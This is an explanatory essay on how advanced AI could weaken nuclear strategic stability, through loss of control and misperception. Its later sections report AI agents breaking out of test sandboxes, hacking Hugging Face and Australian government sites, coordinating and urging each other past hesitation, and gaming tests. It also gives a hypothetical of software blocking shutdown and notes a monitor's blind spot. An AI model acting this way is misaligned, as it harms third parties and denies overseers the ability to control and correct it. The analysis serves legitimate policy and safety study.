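# Advanced AI and Great-Power Strategic Stability: Loss of Control and Misperception

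## What strategic stability means and how it can fail

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival nuclear powers have no incentive to strike first, even in a crisis, or to race to build more weapons. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s, when they feared that the United States and the Soviet Union might end up in a nuclear war that neither wanted. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has revived their concerns because it could weaken stability in two ways. First, the people responsible for an AI system may lose control of it, meaning that they can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Second, governments may misread events, a rival's intentions or the balance of power. Either failure becomes a nuclear danger if it makes a government more willing to strike first or starts an attack that no government chose.

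### The ability to strike back

The classic test of stability comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. Two countries that can each destroy the other are still in danger if whichever strikes first can escape retaliation. Schelling compared them to gunfighters in the Old West. A revolver let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so each had a reason to draw first. If both had been certain of living long enough to fire back with steady aim, neither would have gained by shooting first. By this test, a nuclear balance is stable only if neither side can destroy the other's ability to retaliate by striking first, so having arsenals of equal size does not guarantee stability.

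A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. When two sides can each devastate the other even after being struck first, they live in mutual vulnerability. Counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities, threaten that relationship. Schelling concluded, counterintuitively, that a weapon that can only kill civilians is stabilizing because its owner gains nothing by using it first, while one accurate enough to destroy missiles on the ground tempts its owner to strike first.

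Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that owning nuclear weapons is not enough to deter an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would hold off an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers stood at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, the chance of a given bomber surviving would be about one in a million. A retaliatory force has to meet six requirements in turn, and an enemy can look for the one it meets least well. The force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses and destroy its targets.

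Crisis stability, the absence of an incentive to strike first when war looks possible, is what both men mostly had in mind. Arms-race stability is the absence of an incentive to build more weapons in peacetime, and the two can pull against each other. Schelling showed how with some arithmetic. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack if its retaliation is to deter, and suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. To get the survivors below 100, an attacker needs slightly more than 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against a force of 400, and more than 2,400 against a force of 800. So a treaty that cut both sides to low, equal numbers could make a surprise attack easier. (The arithmetic assumes one warhead per missile. If each missile carries several, the attacker's problem shrinks.)

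The historian Francis Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, doubts that stability was ever really the goal. Strategists never agreed on a definition, and Schelling recommended nuclear coercion at about the same time as stability. In a 1961 memo on the Berlin crisis, which President Kennedy read, Schelling proposed using a few nuclear weapons to raise the level of risk, regardless of their effect on the battle. The Pentagon official Paul Nitze saw that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six, then the first would use twelve, and eventually somebody would decide that a full first strike was sensible. Gavin explains the interest in coercion by Washington's promise to defend distant allies, which it could not easily keep while accepting that it was as vulnerable as its enemy. Two states can therefore be mutually vulnerable even though one government declines to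 base its policy on that fact, and its rival has to guess whether that government will accept its vulnerability in a crisis.

### From sensor to decision

Wohlstetter's third hurdle, making and communicating the decision to retaliate, depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, people and procedures for warning of attack and ordering nuclear use. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to the retired lieutenant general Jack Shanahan in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Under US doctrine, these systems support five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces to carry them out.

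A warning typically begins when a satellite or radar detects something that resembles a missile launch. Computers compare the signal with the patterns a launch should produce and raise an alarm if it matches. Officers on watch then judge whether the alarm is real, if possible by checking it against another kind of sensor. If they believe it is, they report it to senior commanders, who confer with the head of state. The head of state chooses among plans the military prepared long before, and the order goes out to the launch crews. A country with a launch-on-warning posture intends to fire before the incoming warheads land, which can leave only minutes for the whole sequence, as Shanahan notes.

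In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, falsely showed an incoming American attack. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, judges that nuclear war could easily have followed had Petrov trusted the system. That is plausible, but it depends on a guess about how his superiors would have reacted, and they might have doubted the alarm too.

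A false warning of war can arise even when a sensor has detected something real, if an error occurs as the alert passes from one base to another. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), drawing on Scott Sagan's history of nuclear accidents, describes an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A bear set off the intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread to other bases in the region, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin it mistakenly triggered the alarm that signaled the start of a war. A base officer caught the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptor aircraft took off.

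### Misperception and the spiral

An officer who heard a war alarm during the Cuban missile crisis would have been more likely to believe it than one who heard it in a quiet year. The central argument of *Hypotheses on Misperception*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968), is that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories and images they already hold. They do this more when the data are ambiguous and when they are confident in the theory. Part of the evidence came from an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed playing cards to participants. Some cards had suit and color reversed, and participants needed more time to recognize these and at first often took them for normal ones.

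Jervis thought this habit was partly reasonable, because nobody can interpret facts without some theory, and an analyst who revised the theory after every stray report would never hold a view. Winston Churchill, who read Hitler correctly, also fitted each German action to a prior belief and was no more open-minded than Neville Chamberlain. But Jervis argued that scholars and leaders tend to hold on to established views for too long.

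*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) uses "misperception" broadly, to cover wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgments of how others will react. For nuclear rivals, it is useful to sort these errors by what the government is wrong about.

A state can misread an event, as Petrov's superiors might have done. It can also misread intentions. The appeasers of the 1930s thought Hitler's aims were limited, and Hitler doubted in the summer of 1939 that Britain would fight. Finally, it can misread the balance of power, including the likely course of a war. All the participants in the First World War expected it to be short, and few people in 1940 expected France to fall to a rapid armored attack. Mistakes about the balance of power are hard even to identify because, as Jervis remarks, only a war can reveal the true military balance.

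States that misread each other's intentions can become increasingly hostile. Stephen Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as any self-reinforcing conflict process, in which hostile behavior by each side provokes more from the other. One common source is the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make its neighbor less safe. The neighbor arms in response, and each side sees new evidence of the other's hostility. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare compare this spiral model, which Jervis developed in a 1976 book, with a deterrence model. Both attribute war to misperception, but they describe opposite mistakes. In the spiral model, a government expects threats to make its rival comply, but they provoke it instead. In the deterrence model, a government expects concessions to satisfy its rival, but they lead to more demands.

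The two models imply contradictory policies, and no general theory of international politics establishes which to follow. Jervis argued that the Cold War dispute between their supporters came down to different beliefs about what the Soviet Union wanted. A government that is unsure of its rival's aims therefore has no safe default, because either firmness or conciliation could be dangerous, depending on what those aims are.

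Jervis saw two ways a misjudgment like those of 1914 could still start a nuclear war, even though leaders know that such a war would be ruinous. They might think a policy safe when it was very dangerous. Or, late in a deep conflict, they might come to see war as inevitable, and striking first as the only way to limit the damage.

### A simple model of reciprocal fear

That final route is one that a little algebra can describe. The numbers that follow are an illustration and estimate nothing about any real country. Let peace cost a government 0, let being struck first cost it S, and let striking first cost it F, which is smaller than S but still terrible. The government believes that its rival will attack with probability p. If it waits, its expected cost is p × S. If it strikes, its cost is F. Striking first therefore looks better when

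p > F/S.

If S is 100 and F is 80, the government prefers to strike only when it thinks an attack is more than 80 percent likely. Lowering F to 20 lowers that threshold to 20 percent, even though the government would still much rather have peace, as it would when F is 80.

The formula is a special case of one in Daniel Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), which calls the threshold the critical risk. Ellsberg's version also allows for losses under peace. If living with the present situation brings a loss of C, the threshold becomes (F − C)/(S − C). This separates two motives for striking first that writers often confuse. A government attacks preemptively because it believes an enemy attack is imminent, which in the model means that p has risen above the threshold. It attacks preventively because it believes the enemy will become much stronger later, which raises C because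 peace now leads to a worse future. When C reaches F, the threshold is zero, so any chance of an enemy attack is enough to make the government prefer striking. If C rises above F, the government prefers to strike even if it expects no attack.

| Situation (invented numbers) | S | F | C | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation is nearly certain | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A first strike would destroy most of the rival's force | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.20 |
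| The same, with some fear of decline | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.11 |
| The same, with severe fear of decline | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| The rival of the first case adds exposed missiles | 160 | 82 | 0 | 0.51 |

Jervis gives historical cases that resemble the table's rows about decline. Austria and Germany attacked in 1914 largely because they thought events were moving against them, and Japan made a similar calculation in 1941. The bottom row is based on Ellsberg's analysis of a proposal to place unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would have made an American first strike much worse for Moscow, but Moscow could have destroyed most of them by striking first, so S would rise a lot and F hardly at all. They would also have made a first strike more attractive to Washington, which gave Moscow reason to assign a higher p. Submarines and other well-protected weapons reduce the incentive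 to strike first because they raise F for the attacker.

The model takes p as given, but Schelling asked where it comes from. He began with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think that the other is about to, or that the other expects him to. A small temptation to shoot first might then grow as these suspicions build on each other. Schelling tried to model this process with rational players and found, surprisingly, that the fear did not compound. In one worked game, mutual restraint was worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each player also had a known chance of attacking through irrationality or accident. If both chances were 0.2, the players saw that restraint was still best and held back. If one was 0.8 and the other 0.2, the calmer player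 attacked in self-defense, and the other, foreseeing this, chose to attack as well. Either both players chose restraint or both chose to attack, and the tipping point in this example was 0.5.

When Schelling added an imperfect warning system to his model, fear again escalated gradually. Such a system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A government that grows more afraid will demand less evidence before it launches. That raises the chance of a mistaken launch, which gives its rival reason to lower its own standard of evidence, and so on. Both would be safer if both demanded more evidence, but an agreement to do so is hard to enforce because the standard depends mainly on how people will judge an alarm when it comes, which inspectors can't observe.

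The model treats a government as a single rational decision-maker with two options, but a real government can also put forces on alert, telephone the other capital or wait another ten minutes. The model also keeps F the same whether or not the rival is already launching. Ellsberg noted that behavior may also be impulsive or badly coordinated, and that subordinates may act without authority. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* goes further and calls the assumption of rationality untenable, citing evidence that people make worse decisions under intense time pressure. But Ellsberg claimed only that the framework is "a machine for asking useful questions", and it can still serve that purpose. For instance, it shows how different misreadings affect the decision to strike. A false alarm or a mistaken view of the rival's intentions raises p, while a mistaken view of the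 balance of power changes S, F or C and can lower the threshold without changing p.

### The setting in late 2026

The Cold War theory dealt with two main nuclear powers, and there are now three. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 Russia had about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile, the United States about 3,700, and China at least 600, a total that was growing fast. All three are modernizing their arsenals, and Daryl Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026) that they want larger deployed strategic arsenals and "more usable" tactical weapons for regional wars.

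New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended participation in 2023, so each government was already learning less about the other's forces before the limits expired. The wider arms control framework is also in poor condition. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and the recognized nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The NPT's 2026 review conference failed, as did those in 2015 and 2022.

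Schelling foresaw that a third power would make restraint harder. Two rivals can gain by agreeing to be less ready to launch quickly, but they gain less if either must also watch for an attack from another country. The United States now has to plan its warning systems and forces with both Russia and China in mind.

Accounts differ somewhat on how far AI has already entered these systems. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions, but considered indirect use in neighboring intelligence and conventional systems almost certain. A year later the Arms Control Association described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to integrate AI tools into nuclear command and control as well as conventional forces. The difference may partly reflect changes during that year.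 It probably also reflects different views of where NC3 ends, since a conventional sensor or an intelligence summary can shape what a president believes about an attack without being part of any nuclear system.

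## What losing control of AI means in a military setting

AI outside the nuclear systems can still influence a nuclear decision, so a dangerous loss of control can begin far from the launch crews. "Loss of control" covers at least three kinds of failure, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Each can affect a single AI system or a whole process that relies on it.

### Three kinds of failure

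In the simplest form of loss of control, *unintended action*, a system acts outside its operators' intent and they cannot stop it in time. Under *nominal control*, people still formally make the decision, but speed or complexity leaves them no real choice. *Resistance to correction* goes further. A frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, pursues aims its developers did not give it and works against their efforts to change it or shut it down.

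People often confuse loss of control with misuse, ordinary accidents and deliberate delegation. A hypothetical fleet of armed drones patrolling a disputed border illustrates the differences.

| Case | What happens | Have the responsible people lost control of the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended action | The drones chase a target across the border against orders, and the recall signal arrives too late | Yes, until the drones come back |
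| Nominal control | The drones propose forty targets a minute, and one officer must approve or refuse each | Yes, although the officer can refuse any of them |
| Resistance to correction | The software running the fleet blocks a shutdown command so that it can go on with a plan nobody gave it | Yes, perhaps for good |
| Misuse | An officer orders an illegal strike, and the drones carry it out | No, but the government has lost control of the officer |
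| Ordinary accident | A motor fails, a drone falls across the border, and its operators ground the rest | No |
| Deliberate delegation | A commander lets the drones shoot at other drones inside a marked zone for one night and can cancel at any time | No |

Misuse is the easiest problem to distinguish from loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended. They also distinguish two institutional causes. One is organizational failure, for example when so many offices share responsibility that nobody holds it. The other is competitive deployment, when rivals field unsafe systems because neither wants to fall behind. Neither is itself a loss of control, but both make one more likely.

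Accidents are harder to separate from loss of control, because the same malfunction can be just an accident or part of a loss of control, depending on whether a person has a real chance to overrule it. When the Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack in 1983, Stanislav Petrov could doubt the report and did, so this was an accident in a machine that people still controlled. If the procedure had given him ten seconds to answer, the same false alarm would have been part of a loss of control, because he would have had no way to make the decision well.

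Delegating authority to an AI does not by itself mean losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki are concerned with humanity as a whole permanently losing its influence, and they note that people who delegate authority may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Much the same test works for a single command post, where a commander who delegates authority loses control only when they can no longer take it back in time to change the outcome.

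### Perimeter, Poseidon and a ship's guns

Perimeter was a Soviet system that could order nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders stopped responding. Accounts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Horowitz reports that, in most accounts, the system would notify the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack, then check for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets that carried the order to strike the United States.

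On this description, Perimeter was deliberate delegation. Soviet leaders chose the conditions in advance, the generals could apparently halt the process by answering, and the last step still went through officers. But it could have produced a loss of control if the sensors had mistaken some other event for a nuclear explosion while a technical fault cut off the General Staff. The generals would have been alive and opposed to a launch but unable to say so, making any launch an unintended action. The local commanders would have had nominal control, since they could have refused, but all the evidence available to them would have indicated that Moscow was gone. Perimeter therefore depended on one reliable channel to let surviving leaders prevent an unintended launch.

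The American Emergency Action Message system automated less, since a person had to activate it before it automatically delivered the launch order to commanders in the field. Neither system used machine learning, and many parts of the nuclear infrastructure have been automatic since the 1960s, so governments can lose control of nuclear weapons without AI. Machine learning adds a component whose behavior comes from patterns in data. An engineer can read a fixed rule and see what it will do, but this is much harder with a trained model.

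Russia's Poseidon raises a different problem because it could act on an order given long before. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, then in development, that would carry a massive nuclear weapon. Poseidon, formerly known as Status-6, is more like a torpedo than a submarine, and in theory it could wait near the American coast for years. Horowitz notes that experts dispute whether it exists and, if so, how close it is to deployment.

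Whether Poseidon would involve a loss of control depends on which decisions Moscow leaves to software. If a crew fires it at a chosen port and software only steers it there, the attack is an ordinary human decision, about as irrevocable as firing a ballistic missile. If it waits offshore for an order, people still decide whether to attack, but they depend on a link through seawater, which carries signals poorly. If it also attacks on its own when it loses that link, it works like an underwater version of Perimeter. A torpedo that had waited for years could act on instructions from a government that had since changed its policy or its leader, whereas a ballistic missile arrives within the hour, while the people who fired it still hold the same views.

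Long endurance also makes uncrewed nuclear weapons attractive. A bomber without a crew could refuel in the air and stay up for weeks, and a submarine could stay at sea for years, so their owner might at first feel more secure. But nobody would be on board to make a judgment if something odd happened in a crisis. Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. The US Air Force decided against that option for its new B-21. General Robin Rand, who then headed Global Strike Command, explained in 2016, "I like the man in the loop."

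A more modest case is an automated defense that fires under standing orders. For example, a captain who expects a missile attack might switch the ship's guns to automatic, so that they fire at anything approaching above a set speed. This is delegation, because the captain chooses when and where to use automatic fire and can switch it off. If the guns then hit a passenger aircraft, they have fired as instructed, but at a target the captain never meant to hit, and the burst is over before anyone can reach the switch. This is an unintended action that lasts a few seconds, after which the captain is in control again.

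Suppose a cautious navy requires a sailor to approve every shot. The rule may help against one missile, but if thirty arrive together, the sailor will have time only to press the button, not to judge each shot, and human control becomes nominal. This may well be worse than giving the system narrow authority to fire, with a good off switch, because everyone involved can mistakenly believe that a person is deciding.

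### How speed could leave leaders without a choice

The argument that AI will push nuclear states toward nominal control begins with conventional war. Militaries adopt AI partly to operate at what Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, called "machine speed". Software that recognizes patterns, coordinates forces and advises commanders could let one side act before the other has finished reacting to its last move.

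The slower side then has reason to fear losing a conventional war before its leaders can think properly about nuclear weapons. It may also fear decapitation, an attack that kills those leaders or cuts them off from their forces. A government with these fears can adopt launch on warning. It can also pre-delegate, giving lower-ranking officers the authority to launch in certain circumstances, such as when they lose contact with the capital.

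Launch on warning and pre-delegation both protect the ability to retaliate by removing a check. Launch on warning gives up time in which people might discover that an alarm is false. Pre-delegation increases the number of people who can start a nuclear war and lets them do so without asking the person who could forbid it.

Horowitz adds that people under time pressure rely more on fast, intuitive thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, and less on the slower deliberation of System 2. Hypersonic missiles could create the same time pressure, but with AI a hurried officer can also hand the judgment to an algorithm, and may trust it too much.

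A government that believes its rival's AI could win a war within hours may loosen its own launch rules, and the looser rules will be just as dangerous if the belief is false as if it is true.

Faster machines can also give leaders more time to decide, which the argument tends to leave out. Suppose, hypothetically, that a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and that detecting and confirming it takes four, leaving leaders six minutes. If AI cuts detection and confirmation to one minute, they have nine, and Horowitz suggests that the extra time could reduce pressure to launch hastily on a false warning. But if the rival's next missiles arrive in five minutes, leaders have only four, fewer than the original six. AI in early warning could therefore help leaders without fully making up for faster missiles.

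### Why militaries might hold back

Much of the speed argument assumes that states will act against their own obvious interests. Horowitz presents the counterargument that militaries want their weapons to work, and a warning system with serious safety flaws does not work. Militaries also test equipment strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI for critical systems is already a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Leaders try to preserve their freedom to decide whether a war becomes nuclear, which automating the launch would give up. Under human control, tired, angry or badly trained people also make fatal mistakes that an algorithm might avoid.

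An obvious objection is that militaries everywhere run computer networks with well-known vulnerabilities. Horowitz answers that such a network works well until somebody hacks it, whereas an algorithm may fail with no enemy involved, because its training data were inadequate or because someone used it for the wrong job. This answer is only partly convincing, because a flaw of that kind will deter a buyer only if testing reveals it, and nobody can rehearse a nuclear crisis in full. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole command enterprise in a real crisis.

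The wish to keep options open can also be a reason to delegate. A leader who expects to survive the first hour of a war has good reason to keep launch authority, but one who expects to die in it can preserve the option of retaliation only by giving another person or a machine the power to launch. Horowitz allows for this, concluding that states are less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways when they are more confident in their second-strike capability, and more likely to when they are less confident. The wish to keep options open is therefore a strong reason not to delegate for a country with well-hidden submarines, but a much weaker one for a country that fears losing its missiles and its capital.

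American practice supports part of it. In June 2026, five months after the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, Scharre and Depp (2026) found in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI for nuclear operations was clearly a lower priority. Some work continued, such as on NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. It had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for recent operations in Iran.

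These priorities fit a military that would rather keep machines away from launch decisions. They also fit the first step of the speed argument, because planning and operations are where conventional war would get faster. The United States has a large and well-hidden submarine force, so its restraint is weak evidence of how governments less confident that their forces would survive an attack will act.

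Faster decisions are attractive even in nuclear command. General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and would keep it subordinate to human authority. Those aims are compatible, but a person who decides faster, using material that a machine has prepared, is closer to nominal control. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the assessments in front of them, and that in a crisis they may have no time to ask. A president in that position would have full authority to launch but little ability to check the reasons for doing so.

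The reply is strongest against the fear that a government will hand the launch decision to a machine. It is much weaker against the problem of nominal control, which can result from many sensible purchases by a military that never intended to give up control.

### The laboratory incidents of 2026

The best public evidence about AI systems escaping their developers' control comes from companies. In July 2026, several OpenAI models got out of a test environment that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking skills. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks step by step with little supervision. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Agents that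 should have worked separately also left messages for one another and divided up the work.

No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the behavior largely to cheating. The agents were searching for the answers to their test, and training had sometimes rewarded similar shortcuts. Some tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, and it paused. Another agent then sent it a "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

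OpenAI had chances to notice earlier. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how important this was. Engineers closed the routes they had found, but the agents found others within days. A security alert led the company to the activity on July 19, more than a week after the agents had turned to Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and later quarantined the main model, so its loss of control lasted about as long as it was unaware of the problem.

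The agents may have returned after the July repairs because they were still seeking the test answers and treated the closed route as another obstacle, regardless of who had closed it or why. This is a simpler explanation than resistance to correction. Better evidence that agents took on new aims is that some stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access that might be useful to the group. OpenAI lists this tendency to adopt goals from one another among the causes of the incident. The developers did not ask for this behavior, though it falls short of a model having a lasting purpose of its own.

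The disclosure prompted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to search the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly left its test environment connected, so they did not have to break out. Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is the fit between a model's behavior and its developers' intentions.

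Within six weeks the company had revised its explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, attributed the incidents to two alignment problems as well as poor operational security. The models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and they had been reckless in pursuing the task. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and conceded that it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their written reasoning. When researchers replayed the most worrying incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

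Sealing the test environment would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but it doesn't address cases where a model is meant to have internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave a Claude model such access in a separate test, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model took unauthorized actions there too. Monitoring also has limits. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behavior from its own incidents, but another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the most worrying incident because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitor also classified the situation as one.

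Governments were among those affected. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologizes for models that accessed Australian government websites without authorization in June, during training and testing. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, but not into individuals' medical records. Australian officials learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened. *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed a hack into another Australian agency.

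Developers have also sometimes been able to correct a misbehaving model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long-running tasks, that misbehaved during internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, retrained the model, added monitoring and then restored limited use.

### From test networks to military ones

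All these incidents involved unintended action, but they offer little evidence of resistance to correction. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, compares the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after launch, and is skeptical of those who see bad intentions in the software. The comparison is fair for Anthropic's incidents but incomplete for OpenAI's, since a stray missile does not pass directions to other missiles. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calling the Hugging Face attack the most "visceral" evidence yet of how a loss of control over advanced AI might look. The description is apt, but the attack is evidence about only one kind of work.

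The models in these incidents had reduced safeguards and instructions to break into something, and they ran in tests that reward persistence and that companies repeat many thousands of times. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where Claude has no instruction to carry out a cyberattack. But a military hacking unit might want a model with its safeguards off and an order to keep trying. The incidents are therefore most relevant to offensive cyber operations. They are less relevant to campaign-planning software and barely relevant to launch control, since a government can exclude such models from it altogether.

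In 2025, Shanahan thought it highly likely that militaries would eventually adopt AI agents, and argued that enforcing prohibitions on an agent would be far harder than directing it toward a task. Anthropic's incidents fit that warning. The prompts specified what the models should capture but not which systems were off limits. The company now asks its testing partners to state what is in and out of scope, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". Clearer orders would help a military too, but they would not have been enough at OpenAI, where at least one agent recognized that it was probably exceeding its task.

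The delays in detection may be what matters most for nuclear stability. OpenAI took more than a week to discover what its agents were doing to another American company, and Australia's government did not learn for months what had happened to its own websites. If a military's agents strayed into a rival's command network, that military could be among the last to know, and it could not recall the agents or explain their actions until it found out.

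People can also come close to a disaster without losing control of an AI system. In Biddle's main example, an American analyst used a language model to produce an intelligence report about a Chinese ship. The report was false because the model had given the analyst false information, and the military began to act on it. Nobody had lost control of the model in any of the three ways.

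## How AI errors can make people misread events

An AI system that stays under control can still endanger stability if people believe false information it produces. The clearest public example so far is a false report about a Chinese ship, which Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, September 18).

### The Chinese ship

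In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). This was apparently a hallucination, a false statement that a language model produces as fluently as a true one.

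The analyst did not catch the error and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready to board. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called it off.

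CNN's account relies on unnamed sources, and some parts have more support than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the key paragraphs. Four people described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said planes were in the air. Only one person called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war."

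CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, gave no immediate comment. Three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that their letter cites public reports and does not independently establish what happened. It is also unclear whether officials took a second look because a routine rule required it,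 in which case the system worked, though very late, or because somebody happened to be suspicious, in which case it nearly failed.

The remark about almost starting a war is hard to assess. In 1993 American officials mistakenly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. AI played no part in that mistake. After a weeks-long standoff, China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found no such chemicals. The affair left a lasting grievance in Beijing but did not lead to war. An armed boarding in wartime would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, especially if someone had resisted. But war would still have required several more decisions in Washington and Beijing, and officials might have discovered the error at any of them.

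The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Schuler observes that the familiar format apparently made the finding look like conventional intelligence. A note saying that a chatbot had found nuclear components would have raised questions. Officers further up the chain could not allow for a chatbot's weaknesses if they didn't know one was involved.

According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets. There are many opportunities for such mistakes. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) describes how widely Pentagon staff use the department's AI portal. The office that oversees the department's responsible use of AI had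 filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### Automation bias

The analyst's mistake resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists have studied since the 1990s. Horowitz describes it as letting a machine make judgments that people are better placed to make, such as those that require improvising or working with incomplete information.

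In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave participants a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The participants without the computer did better at monitoring. Those with it made errors of omission, missing events it did not point out, and errors of commission, following its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

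The same researchers reported in 2000 that participants made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Participants made errors of omission when their vigilance lapsed, and errors of commission partly because they ignored other information and partly because they believed the machine had better judgment. This suggests that telling people to stay alert would do little for an analyst who has contrary evidence but assumes the software has already accounted for it.

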